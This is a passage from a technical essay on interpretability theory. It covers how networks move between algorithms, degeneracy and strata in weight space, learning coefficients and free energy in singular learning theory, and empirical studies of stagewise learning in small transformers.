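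*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar order of events mathematically, using a model in which data come from a mixture of topics. To specialise in those topics, any learner needs more training data than the process generating the data has parameters. The amount of data needed for the in-context strategy doesn't depend on the number of topics, so this strategy comes first when there are many. Transformers trained on the same data matched both predictions.

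However, training does not produce all mixtures equally often. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the circuits of networks trained on Park and colleagues' task. Networks that memorised moved gradually from counting single states to counting pairs, but networks that generalised did so abruptly. The abrupt change came with an induction head, a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what followed them. With about 94 training chains, some random starting weights led to an induction head and others led to memorising, with few networks in between. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula also predicts that the shares change rapidly when they are nearly equal. A scale from 0 to 1 can therefore describe these networks correctly even though most of them are near its ends.

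### Mixing and pruning

In an online discussion of how networks change algorithms, one commenter, who was reasoning from chip design, doubted that small steps could turn one kind of multiplier into a very different one without making it worse along the way. The examples were a multiplier built from a cascade of adders and one that uses Karatsuba's method, which splits numbers into halves to save multiplications. Another commenter proposed a network that contains both and outputs

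a·cascade(x, y) + (1 − a)·Karatsuba(x, y),

with a falling from 1 to 0. The first commenter replied that this was "pruning from A+B to B" and not a move from A to B.

The reply is fair for this mixture, because at a = 1 the network already contains a complete Karatsuba multiplier that doesn't yet affect the output. But the path can start earlier, when the Karatsuba part still has random weights. While its outgoing weight is zero, its other weights can change gradually into a working multiplier without affecting the output. Lowering a then completes a continuous path from a network with only the first algorithm to one that relies entirely on the second, and the answers stay correct throughout. This path requires spare units, and training may never follow it. The commenter who proposed the mixture thought a network was unlikely to develop two multiplication algorithms at the same time.

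On the first part of this path, the second algorithm becomes more complete but has no effect on the output. On the second part, it is already complete and its influence on the output grows. A single share can't describe both changes. The rebuilt networks in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* measure something like completeness, while the shares in Park and colleagues' fits measure influence, so a network could score high on one and low on the other.

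### The paradox of the heap

In the long-debated paradox of the heap, if removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, then a single grain is a heap, which is absurd. But if removing one grain can make that difference, then some exact number of grains seems to make a heap while one fewer does not. The same dilemma arises for networks, with small steps along the path in place of grains.

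The three best-known responses give different verdicts on the network at t = 0.5.

Degree theories are the philosophical version of the view that networks run algorithms to a degree. They hold that "this network runs A" can be partly true, perhaps to degree 0.5. Each step of the paradox is then almost completely true, but the small losses of truth add up to a false conclusion.

Supervaluationists hold that there are many acceptable places to draw the line. A statement is true if it is true wherever one draws the line, and false if it is false wherever one draws it. "This network runs A" is neither true nor false at t = 0.5. But "the network switches at some point" is true, because every acceptable line puts the switch somewhere, though different lines put it at different points. This fits interpretability research quite well, since investigators can reasonably choose different tolerances.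 The |x| network at t = 0.95, for instance, passes the test for its second algorithm with a tolerance of 0.1 and fails it with a tolerance of 0.01.

Epistemicists, most famously Timothy Williamson, hold that a sharp boundary exists but that we can't know where it is. On this view, the network at t = 0.5 either runs A or doesn't. Investigators can measure every weight and activation, so the unknown fact would have to be about what "runs A" means. Epistemicists accept this and say that usage fixes a word's exact boundary in a way too complicated to trace. This is hard to believe about "heap", which people have used for centuries, and harder to believe about "runs the trigonometric algorithm", which a small group of researchers has used for a few years.

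Degree theories, supervaluationism and epistemicism don't predict different experimental results. Each gives up a different requirement on how networks are labelled with algorithms. A degree theory replaces the labels with numbers, so it alone needs a way to calculate them. Supervaluationists leave networks in the middle of the path without a definite label. Epistemicists accept that at one unknown point on the path, an arbitrarily small change in the parameters can change the label.

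### Choosing the pure algorithms

To calculate shares, researchers need a list of pure algorithms, which they usually get by studying finished networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive measures of progress from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues could calculate restricted loss at step 5,000 only because they knew which five frequencies the network would end up using. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) similarly criticizes an earlier theory of how networks learn modular addition for having to presuppose that Fourier waves are relevant to the task. "The trigonometric method" may also be more than one item on the list, since *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work that found two different trigonometric circuits, the clock and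 the pizza.

A reasonable list of candidate algorithms can also miss the one that the network ends up with. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to label a handwritten character after seeing two others with their labels. One of the two labelled characters was always of the same kind as the third, and each kind kept the same label throughout training. A network could therefore copy the label of the matching character or recall the label from training. The networks first learned to copy. They ended up recalling the label from training, but could do so only if that label appeared somewhere in the sequence, so their final strategy fits neither description.

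A list of only copying and pure recall would have left out this strategy. A fit whose shares must add up to 1 would still have produced two numbers, and only a poor match to the outputs could have revealed the omission. On ordinary training sequences, the match might have been good anyway, because all three strategies give the right answer there. Singh and colleagues could track the balance between copying and the final strategy only by swapping the two labels, so that the strategies gave opposite answers. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to about 20 million training sequences, and the balance shifted gradually from copying to the final strategy.

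The two strategies also shared much of the network. Singh and colleagues took the second layer from the end of training and put it into earlier versions of the network. Except at the very start of training, these versions behaved much as they had before. The second layer therefore served both strategies, and the shift from one to the other took place in the first layer. A network whose behaviour is half copying doesn't necessarily use half of its parts to copy.

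Even a share of 1 may not identify the mechanism. Gibson and colleagues found that the circuit networks normally use to memorise Markov chains can also generalise if the network is wide enough and there are enough chains. When they forced the second attention layer to spread its attention evenly, which rules out an induction head, a sufficiently wide network still showed all four kinds of behaviour. Two networks could therefore both get a share of 1 for inference from pairs even if only one had an induction head.

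Shares also depend on the assumed rule for combining the algorithms. Park et al. and Wurgaft et al. average the algorithms' probabilities. In a simulation of grokking, Varma et al. instead add scores, which the network then converts into probabilities. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question A gives "yes" a probability of 99%, B gives it 50%, and the network gives it 91%. If the network averages probabilities, A's share is (0.91 − 0.5)/(0.99 − 0.5), or about 0.84. If it averages scores, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)), A's score is 4.6, B's is 0, and the network's is 2.3, so A's share is about 0.5. With many questions, one rule will usually fit better than the other, and the nearly perfect fits in Park et al.'s experiments are evidence for averaging probabilities in that task. But a good fit doesn't show which algorithms are the pure ones. If M is an even mixture of A and B, a network that is 75% A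 and 25% B is also 50% A and 50% M. Preferring the first description requires a further reason, such as B being simpler than M.

When two algorithms compute the same function, a network's outputs cannot show how much each contributes. The network with two multipliers outputs the product of x and y for every value of a, so every pair of shares fits its outputs perfectly. Cases like this started the representation problem. Ablation would still recover a, because the two multipliers have no parts in common and removing one leaves the other's contribution. If they shared a layer, as the strategies in Singh and colleagues' networks do, ablating it would damage both, and it would be unclear how to divide the damage between them.

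The ends of the scale also need a definition, because a share of 0.3 is meaningful only relative to a network that runs purely A and another that runs purely B. For the two multipliers, the natural choices are a = 1 and a = 0, where one multiplier's outgoing weight is exactly zero.

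## The view that boundaries lie where weights stop mattering

When a = 0, the cascade multiplier has no effect on the output, so the weights inside it can take any value. When a = 0.001, they matter slightly. Furman suspects that settings of this kind, where some weights stop mattering, give a continuous weight space its discrete structure. Murfet and Troiani have worked out the idea mathematically for Turing machines. If it also holds for neural networks, a subroutine disappears from a path at an exact point, which can be found without choosing a tolerance.

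### Degenerate points

A weight setting w is degenerate if the weights can move away from it in some direction without changing the function to first order. Formally, there is a non-zero direction v such that, for every input x,

d/ds f_{w+sv}(x) = 0 at s = 0.

A small step of size s in that direction changes the output by far less than s, and perhaps not at all.

The network f(x) = x + w·relu(x − c), with inputs between −1 and 1, copies its input and has a subroutine that adds w to the slope once the input passes the threshold c. With w = 0.5, moving c from 0 to 0.1 changes the output for x = 1 from 1.5 to 1.45. With w = 0, the subroutine is absent and moving c doesn't change the output, so every setting with w = 0 is degenerate.

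The rank of the derivative is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the function. Changing w tilts the output above the threshold, and changing c shifts it up or down there. The rank is therefore 2 unless w is zero, in which case changing c has no effect and the rank is 1.

Setting c = 0 and w = 1 − t removes the subroutine gradually as t rises from 0 to 1. The rank is 2 for every t below 1 and drops to 1 at t = 1, so the boundary is exactly at t = 1. At t = 0.999 the subroutine changes no output by more than a thousandth, but it still counts as present because its threshold still matters. Like any property that jumps, the rank isn't robust where it jumps, but a sufficiently small change to the weights can only raise it or leave it unchanged. Settings with fewer working parts therefore lie at the edges of regions where more parts work.

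Many other properties also jump somewhere along a path, but this one is worth taking more seriously because it comes from the parameter-to-function map itself, not from an investigator's choice, and because it affects training. When w = 0, the slope of the loss with respect to c is zero, so it gives gradient descent no information about where to put the threshold until w has moved.

Furman's own example is a dead unit, which outputs zero for every input. The subroutine above is dead whenever c is greater than 1, and then neither of its weights matters and the rank is 0. A network with a dead unit behaves exactly like a smaller network without it, so a network's effective size can depend on its weights even though its architecture is fixed. This must be possible if subroutines are to appear and disappear during training.

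### Strata

In this example, the settings with w = 0 form a line, the settings with a dead unit fill a region, and the remaining settings are not degenerate. Such a space divides into smooth pieces, often of different dimensions, which mathematicians call strata. Furman hopes strata will turn out to correspond to programs.

Linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers, show what this might look like. A linear network with two inputs and two outputs multiplies its input by a 2 × 2 matrix. The matrices of rank 2 form a four-dimensional stratum, those of rank 1 form a three-dimensional one, and the zero matrix is a single point. In general, the m × n matrices of rank r form a stratum of dimension r(m + n − r). When the rank drops from 2 to 1, the output depends on only one linear combination of the inputs, so it is natural to think of the network as having lost a component.

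But those are strata of functions, and the strata of weights can differ from them. Suppose the network has two layers, with 2×2 matrices A and then B. It has eight weights, but the function depends on only four numbers, so every weight setting is degenerate, and only a drop in the rank of the derivative below 4 could mark a boundary. If A has rank 2 and B has rank 1, only one quantity reaches the output. Small changes to B can still produce every nearby function, though, so the derivative has rank 4. Its rank drops only if A and B both have rank below 2. Counting the quantities that reach the output therefore puts the boundary in a different place from counting the independent weight changes that affect the function.

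In networks with tanh units, extra degeneracy comes from redundant units. A network is reducible if a smaller network of the same type computes the same function. With one hidden layer, this happens if a unit's outgoing weight is zero, if a unit's output is constant, or if two units duplicate each other and could be merged. *Computational Complexity of Detecting Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Neural Network Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) studies these parameter settings and those near them.

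Almost every setting of the weights is irreducible. In an irreducible network, only reordering the hidden units or flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit leaves the function unchanged. A network with three hidden units therefore has 3! × 2³ = 48 settings that compute the same function, and any continuous path between two of them changes the function along the way.

The weights of a reducible network can change in many more ways without changing its output. If two units both compute tanh(x), with outgoing weights of 0.3 and 0.7, any other pair of outgoing weights that adds up to 1 gives the same output. Once one of those weights reaches zero, that unit's incoming weights can change freely too. Farrugia-Roberts proved that the parameter settings that compute the same reducible function form a connected set. If most of the units are redundant, a path of at most seven straight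 segments joins any two of these settings.

This narrows the representation problem for networks of this type. A path can change the mechanism while keeping the function fixed only if every network on it is reducible. The same was true of the multiplier path, where the Karatsuba part could form without affecting the output only while its outgoing weight was zero. If two tanh networks of the same size have no spare units and agree on a whole interval of inputs, they have the same mechanism, up to reordering units and flipping signs. Networks that agree only on a finite list of inputs, such as the 12,769 sums, can still have different mechanisms.

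### The |x| network with biases

The |x| network computes the same function for every t, so it is a good test of whether degeneracy can mark a change of mechanism. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* explains that multiplying a rectifier's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the function unchanged. Every point on the network's path is therefore degenerate, so only additional degeneracy could mark a boundary.

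Give each of the two rectifiers a bias, a constant added to its input, which starts at zero. The network then has seven weights: three for each rectifier and one for the direct connection. Apart from the kink at x = 0 itself, small changes to these weights can alter the output in four ways:

- change its slope for positive inputs
- change its slope for negative inputs
- shift it by a constant for positive inputs, through the first rectifier's bias
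- shift it by a constant for negative inputs, through the second rectifier's bias.

The last effect is proportional to the second rectifier's outgoing weight, 1 − t. The rank of the derivative is therefore 4 for every t below 1 and 3 at t = 1, where the second rectifier no longer contributes to the output.

On this view, there is no boundary at t = 0, where the direct connection drops out. That connection is a single weight, and no other weights act through it, so no others stop mattering when it is zero. The algorithm that adds the outputs of two rectifiers therefore has no boundary, while the algorithm that doubles one rectifier's output and subtracts x exists only at t = 1. Few people comparing the two procedures would expect this difference.

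Even the boundary at t = 1 depends on the architecture. If the network also has an output bias, a constant added to its final output, it can shift every output up and then shift the outputs for positive inputs back down. This moves only the outputs for negative inputs and doesn't require the second rectifier, so the rank is 4 at t = 1 as well.

The point t = 1 is still special because the weight settings near it that compute |x| form two pieces that cross there. On one piece, the second rectifier contributes to the output, so its bias has to be zero. On the other, its outgoing weight is zero and its bias can vary. Such a crossing is a singularity, a point where a set isn't smooth, but the rank of the derivative doesn't detect this one.

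### Turing machines with noisy codes

Murfet and Troiani study singularities in the space of noisy codes that Clift and colleagues built, where the ordinary programs are the corners. A Turing machine's code is a table with a row for each combination of a symbol and an internal state. Each row gives the symbol to write, the next state and the move to make. A machine with three symbols and two states has six rows. Each row can be wrong in five ways (two wrong symbols, one wrong state and two wrong moves), so there are 30 directions leading away from a corner.

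An error syndrome records which of the universal machine's samples from the code were wrong, and what each one was instead. For each error type i, the influence function gᵢ(x) counts the ways a single error of that type can make the output wrong for input x.

These counts determine the geometry around the program. Let wᵢ be the probability of an error of type i. When all these probabilities are small, the chance of a wrong output on x is approximately the sum of gᵢ(x)wᵢ over all types of error. Murfet and Troiani square this chance and average it over the inputs, which gives a function H. Near the program,

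H(w) ≈ Σᵢⱼ E[gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x)] wᵢwⱼ,

where E is the average over inputs. The second derivatives of H form a matrix called the Hessian, whose entries are therefore

∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = 2E[gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x)].

The Hessian of H measures how sharply H curves in each direction. Its rank is the number of independent influence functions, just as the rank of the derivative is the number of independent changes to a network's function. A program is degenerate if the effects of one error across all inputs equal a weighted sum of the effects of other errors. H is easier to work with than the loss, and Murfet and Troiani prove that, at a program that solves the task, the two have the same flat directions to second order.

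They calculate the whole Hessian for a machine called detectA, which accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains at least one A. The machine starts in the state "reject". If it reads a B, it moves right and stays in that state, and if it reads an A, it switches to "accept" and stops moving. Murfet and Troiani run it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. Of the 30 types of error, 24 never change the output on their own. For example, the machine never starts on a blank square, so it doesn't matter what it would write there. These are the influence functions of the other six:

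| Symbol and state | Error | A | B | AB | BA | AA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank, reject | Accepts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, reject | Rejects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, accept | Rejects | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, reject | Accepts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B, reject | Doesn't move | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, reject | Moves left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Three of these errors have proportional effects. To accept BA, the machine has to move off the B and then accept the A, and it wrongly rejects the string if either step fails. The six rows therefore contain only four independent patterns, and the Hessian has rank 4 in a space of 30 dimensions. One of the four curved directions corresponds entirely to the error of rejecting after the machine has accepted an A. This fits the machine's design, because its answer depends on staying in the accepting state.

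The Hessian doesn't detect errors that matter only in combination. On the input A, the machine might wrongly replace the A with a B. This error alone is harmless because the machine has already accepted. But if it then reads the B and a second error sends it back to "reject", the output is wrong. Murfet and Troiani show that higher derivatives of H count such combinations.

### One function, two geometries

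Murfet and Troiani also consider a second machine for the same task, which an earlier computer search had found. It works differently, for example by moving left after finding an A. They compare the two machines' influence functions for only one error, rejecting instead of accepting on first reading an A, and the functions are identical. So this comparison gives no evidence that the two machines have different geometries, and they don't calculate the second machine's full Hessian.

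The better argument comes from the formula. It depends on which entries affect which inputs, and two programs can differ in this while giving the same outputs. Suppose there are two equally common inputs and two entries in the code. One program uses the first entry for the first input and the second entry for the second input. If each error has one way to cause a failure, the influence functions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the Hessian is

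[1 0; 0 1],

which has rank 2. Another program uses the first entry for both inputs and never uses the second. Its influence functions are (1, 1) and (0, 0), and its Hessian is

[2 0; 0 0],

which has rank 1. The programs have the same outputs but different geometries.

Murfet and Troiani derive a more general version of this for machines that sort their inputs into two classes and handle each class with a separate set of instructions. An error in one set can't affect the other class, so the product gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) is zero for every input x if i and j belong to different sets. The Hessian therefore has a block of zeros in the entries that pair one set with the other. This block is a recognisable geometric sign of separate control paths, but it doesn't prove on its own that a machine has them.

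### The learning coefficient

Two programs can have Hessians of the same rank and still differ in their higher derivatives. The learning coefficient takes these into account. It comes from singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that deals with models whose best settings are degenerate. Let K(w) be the amount by which the average loss at w exceeds its lowest possible value. Near a setting where K is zero, the volume of the settings with K(w) < ε shrinks as ε becomes smaller. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it shrinks in proportion to

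ε^λ,

and the exponent λ is the learning coefficient. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so more of the nearby settings are almost as good.

If K = w² for a single weight, then K is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. The width of this range is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If K = w⁴, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. If K is quadratic in each of d weights, λ is d/2, and a direction in which K stays at zero adds nothing to λ. For the network x + w·relu(x − c), λ is calculated at each setting using the function that setting computes as the target. With c between −1 and 1, λ is 1 if the subroutine is present and 1/2 if w is zero. If the subroutine is dead, λ is 0.

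For models built from smooth formulas such as tanh, λ is always a rational number. A quantity that moves continuously between two different values must pass through irrational numbers, so along a path λ either stays the same or jumps. This makes λ a much better source of discrete labels than an ablation error, which can vary continuously.

The coefficient is also related to how a program works. Suppose a machine still gives the right answer whenever at most C samples are wrong. A failure then requires at least C + 1 errors, so near the program H is at most proportional to the 2(C + 1)th power of the distance from it. The settings with H below ε therefore include a ball whose radius is proportional to ε^(1/(2(C+1))), which means that in d dimensions

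λ ≤ d/(2(C + 1)).

If Murfet and Troiani allow only detectA's 24 individually harmless errors, then d = 24 and C = 1, so λ is at most 6. Without error correction, the bound would be 12. These bounds apply only when the other six errors are excluded. Error correction can also require extra instructions, which can go wrong too, so adding it to a machine doesn't necessarily lower λ in the full space.

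Differences in geometry affect learning because a Bayesian learner with enough data favours the program with the lowest λ among those that fit equally well. Murfet and Troiani conclude that such a learner can favour one algorithm over another even if their predictions are identical.

### Trained networks and exact degeneracy

In tanh networks, reducible settings have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in weight space. A randomly chosen setting would never be reducible, and training usually only approaches reducible settings. Suppose weight decay shrinks an unused weight by 0.1% at every step and nothing else affects it. After 10,000 steps, the weight is about 0.00005 of its original size but still not zero, so by the strict definition the part behind it is still present.

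Networks of rectifiers can be an exception. In the example with inputs between −1 and 1, the subroutine is dead for every c greater than 1. These values form a region rather than a thin line, so a network can stay inside it when its weights change slightly. But where the region begins depends on the range of inputs. If the inputs extended to 2, the subroutine would work again at c = 1.5.

Farrugia-Roberts replies more generally that reducible settings may have no volume, but their neighbourhoods do, and these extend throughout weight space. A network in such a neighbourhood computes nearly the same function as a smaller network, so it is approximately compressible. Being near a reducible setting also affects training. In the example, the slope of the loss with respect to the threshold c is proportional to the weight w, so training adjusts c extremely slowly when w is 0.001.

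This is a good answer to the objection that degeneracy is irrelevant to trained networks, but it doesn't preserve the exact boundary. Someone has to decide how near counts as near enough, and the proposal was supposed to avoid needing such a tolerance.

The amount of training data could set the cutoff for when a weight stops mattering. When w = 0.001 and c = 0, removing the subroutine changes the output by an average squared error of about 0.00000017 over inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1. If the data contain noise of ordinary size, a learner needs millions of examples to detect this difference. With far fewer, it would treat the network much like one with no subroutine. The cutoff would then depend on the learning problem instead of the investigator's choice. But it would move as the amount of data grew, and it would be blurred because evidence accumulates gradually.

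### Dependence on the encoding

The geometry of a Turing machine depends on the universal machine that runs its code, and on how Murfet and Troiani translate that universal machine into the formal logic that defines the noisy version. In their example, a universal machine could recognise part of a program, look up the answer in a built-in table and skip the intermediate steps. The geometry would then not reflect how the skipped part works. They write in their appendix that there is "no question of this geometry being canonically associated" to a Turing machine.

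They don't regard this as a defect, because they think a program's internal structure depends on how it is executed as well as on its table of instructions. It is therefore reasonable that a different way of running the program has a different geometry. Some features of the geometry might hold for many universal machines, much as the length of the shortest program for a task depends only to a limited extent on the programming language. But they acknowledge that no existing theory establishes this for the geometry.

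Researchers who study one trained neural network don't have to choose a universal machine, because the architecture determines how the weights produce the output, and training acts on those weights. Comparing different architectures is harder. A difference in λ between them may reflect how their designers set up the weights and have nothing to do with the algorithms. Suppose a designer replaces w with u³ in the example network. The new network can compute exactly the same functions, and the subroutine still disappears at zero, but λ there is 1/6 instead of 1/2 because K is proportional to u⁶.

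A more serious difference between the two cases is that Murfet and Troiani built their continuous Turing machine so that small movements away from a program correspond to particular errors in running it, while nobody designed neural networks to have this property. They point out that for most ways of making a Turing machine continuous, the geometry would have no deep connection with the program's structure. They extend their conclusion to neural networks only as a hypothesis.

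### Where a program's territory ends

Even in the space of noisy codes, the theory describes the surroundings of points that are already programs but doesn't divide the rest of the space among those programs. For example, an instruction might be "move left" with probability 0.5 and "move right" with probability 0.5. The nearest programs on either side have well-defined geometries, but neither geometry determines which program the halfway machine runs.

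The difficulty also arises when every point on a path solves the task perfectly. Clift and colleagues found that the solutions to a task typically form an extended set that includes more than the separate ordinary programs. The detectA machine, for example, never uses its instruction for reading a blank in the accepting state. Gradually changing that instruction from "stay" to "move left" produces another ordinary program, and the output stays correct throughout. The two programs have different codes, but whether they are different algorithms depends on whether an instruction that never runs is part of the algorithm.

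For the two multipliers, the degenerate points are at the ends of the path, so degeneracy gives three labels: pure Karatsuba at a = 0, pure cascade at a = 1, and a hybrid everywhere else. This classification is precise, but it puts the networks at a = 0.001 and a = 0.999 in the same category, although the first network's output depends almost entirely on the Karatsuba multiplier and the second's on the cascade. Separating them requires either a tolerance or some further fact, such as which networks training tends to produce.

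## The view that learning separates the algorithms

Training may hardly ever produce the networks in the middle of a path between two algorithms. On this view, weight space has no sharp boundaries between algorithms, but training puts nearly all networks into a few regions. So few fall between those regions that leaving the space there unlabelled makes little difference. Such a labelling is incomplete, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

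Clift and colleagues proposed a version of this view for their noisy codes, in which a program corresponds to a phase instead of a single point. A phase is a region that holds most of the probability under given conditions. Physicists similarly call ice and liquid water phases, and one replaces the other as the temperature changes.

### Free energy

A Bayesian learner gives every weight setting a prior probability and revises these probabilities as data come in, instead of choosing one setting. After n examples, a setting with average loss L has a revised, or posterior, probability proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL).

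A region's total probability depends on how well its best setting fits the data and on how many nearby settings fit almost as well. With n examples, a learner can barely distinguish settings whose losses differ by less than 1/n. The volume of settings that close to the best one is roughly proportional to (1/n)^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. The region's probability is therefore roughly proportional to e^(−nL)·n^(−λ), where L is now the lowest loss in the region. The negative logarithm of this is the region's free energy:

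F ≈ n·L + λ·log n.

Sumio Watanabe, who founded singular learning theory, proved a more exact version with further terms that grow more slowly or not at all. The region with lower free energy is more probable, and a difference of 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) makes it ten times as probable as the other.

Suppose one region contains networks with a certain subroutine and another contains networks without it. The subroutine lowers the loss by 0.001 per example and raises λ by 0.5. It therefore gains 0.001n and costs 0.5·log n. With 1,270 examples the cost is larger, and the odds are 10:1 against the subroutine. The two are equal at about 4,170 examples, and by 6,710 the odds are 10:1 in its favour. If both differences are ten times larger, the midpoint stays where it is but the change is much quicker:

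| Reduction in loss | Increase in λ | 10:1 against | Even odds | 10:1 in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 1,270 | 4,170 | 6,710 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 3,900 | 4,170 | 4,430 |

Another tenfold increase would shrink the range to about 50 examples. As the differences grow, the change in the odds gets closer to a jump but stays continuous. Similarly, freezing is in theory perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large body of water, but a glass of water contains so many molecules that the transition looks sharp.

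The formula compares two regions but doesn't guarantee that the space between them is empty. Suppose the loss rises with the square of the missing fraction of the subroutine. At half strength, the loss is then 0.00025 above its minimum. With 4,170 examples and a flat prior, the probability density there is e^(−1.04), or about 35%, of the density at full strength. With the tenfold differences, the figure is 0.003%.

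When two algorithms compute the same function, their losses are equal, so the odds between them depend mainly on λ. In the network with two multipliers, λ is lower at a = 0 and a = 1 than in between, because at those values one multiplier is unused and its weights can vary freely. With enough data, nearly all the probability is on networks that use only one multiplier.

The |x| network is a harder case for this view, because learning leaves no gap between the two ways of computing |x|. The loss is constant along the path, and in the version with biases λ is 2 throughout. The special point at t = 1 affects only one of the formula's smaller terms. Weight decay would favour small values of t, but only gradually, since the smallest possible sum of squared weights for a given t is 4 + t².

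### The toy model of superposition

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested the formula on a network small enough for exact calculations. The toy model, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, compresses several inputs into fewer hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. The main experiment used six inputs, only one of them active at a time, and two hidden units.

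The weights give each input an arrow in a plane, and in many good solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five inputs and ignores the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and a λ of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and a λ of 8.5. The hexagon's λ is higher because it constrains three weights that can vary freely in the pentagon: the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias. Constraining each one adds a half to λ.

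Chen and colleagues used these numbers and a constant for the prior to predict that the hexagon would overtake the pentagon at about 601 examples. Without the constant, the prediction would have been about 445, so the formula's smaller terms can matter. They then drew weight settings from the posterior for ten datasets of each size, using a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability. The hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples.

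Chen and colleagues sorted the samples by counting the polygon's corners and the positive biases. An arbitrarily small change can sometimes add a corner, and so change a sample's label. This hardly mattered with more than 400 examples, because the samples they inspected lay close to known polygons. With fewer examples, more samples lay far from any known polygon, and the sorting became unreliable. So fewer samples lay between the polygons as the data grew, as the view predicts. With 4,000 examples, most of the random walks could no longer cross between polygons and stayed near where they had started.

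Chen and colleagues also trained the network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a small batch of examples. The loss levelled off at values that matched known polygons and then dropped, and the estimated λ rose with each drop. But they never saw SGD make the transition their sampling had confirmed, from the pentagon to the hexagon. They suggest that such a transition may be very unlikely in training if the two regions are far apart or a barrier of high loss separates them. They therefore hypothesise only that every transition in training has a matching Bayesian one. Their analysis was inconclusive for two of the transitions they observed.

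### Two rules for brackets

The pentagon and the hexagon compute different functions, and one has a lower loss. The representation problem is harder when two algorithms fit the data equally well. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) created such a case by training transformers to classify strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Two rules fit all one million training examples. Equal-Count accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets, while Nested also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. Test strings such as ))(( satisfy only Equal-Count, so a network that follows Nested scores 1 on them and one that follows Equal-Count scores 0.

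In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained 100 networks on this task. Most scored low and some scored high, with an average of 0.310. Since both rules fit the training data perfectly, the free-energy formula predicts that raising one rule's λ will make that rule less common. Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affected each rule's λ and used these estimates to design new examples.

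Their first set contained balanced strings with two extra closing brackets added at the end. As predicted, adding these strings to the training data raised λ for Nested and left it almost unchanged for Equal-Count. All 100 networks trained on the new data followed Equal-Count, with an average score of 0.004. A different set, meant to raise λ for Equal-Count, increased the average score to 0.497. The prediction was correct but the reasoning behind it was wrong, because λ fell for both rules and fell further for Nested.

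This is the best evidence that learning separates the algorithms. The networks formed two groups even though the loss did not favour either rule, and changing the data moved networks from one group to the other. However, some networks may have fallen between the groups. Wang and Murfet found their examples using 30 networks whose scores ranged from near 0 to near 1.

Another of their experiments had a more graded result. They changed how much a small language model's training counted words that the model could predict by copying from earlier in the text. When these words counted for nothing, the model formed almost no induction heads, the circuits that do this copying. With normal training it usually formed one and sometimes two, and when the words counted four times as much as normal, it often formed three. The data therefore affected how many induction heads formed as well as whether any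 formed.

### Stages in transformers

If training resembles the Bayesian process, λ should change as a network moves between phases. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for such changes in a language model with about 3 million weights. For each saved copy of the network, they let the weights wander randomly nearby and measured how much the loss rose. A small rise indicates a low λ. They divided training into stages at the points where λ levelled off, and then looked for what the network had learned in each:

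| Training steps | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicting the next token (a word or part of one) from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Using position and predicting common short sequences |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attending to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Copying from earlier text with induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

They found similar stages in a smaller transformer that learned linear regression from examples in its input. During the first 1,000 steps it learned to predict without using the examples, and by step 40,000 it had learned to use them. After that, its predictions got better on typical inputs and worse on unusually large ones.

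These stages can be found without knowing the final mechanism, which is an advantage over the restricted and excluded losses that Nanda and colleagues used for grokking. But the boundaries depend on how much Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the λ curve and on the threshold below which they counted it as level. The heads that later formed the induction circuit also began working together during the second stage, before any measurable change in the network's outputs or attention patterns. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual.

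Their results also don't fully match the theory. In the worked example, the learner moves to a solution with a lower loss and a higher λ, but λ fell in the language model's third stage and in two later stages of the regression model. A fall in λ can also lower the free energy if the loss stays the same, but Hoogland and colleagues regard these stages as an open problem. Strictly, λ is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network usually isn't at one during training.

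*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to networks that learn from rewards. It uses the free-energy formula to predict that these networks move from simple strategies that miss much of the available reward to complex ones that miss little. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that calculations at ordinary points of a set of solutions can give values far from the known learning coefficient, so researchers also need to examine the singular points.

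### Movement between saddle points

Saddle points can also make training proceed in stages, and this explanation doesn't involve Bayesian learning. At a saddle point, the slope of the loss is zero, but the loss still falls in some direction. Gradient descent slows down near such a point and speeds up as it leaves.

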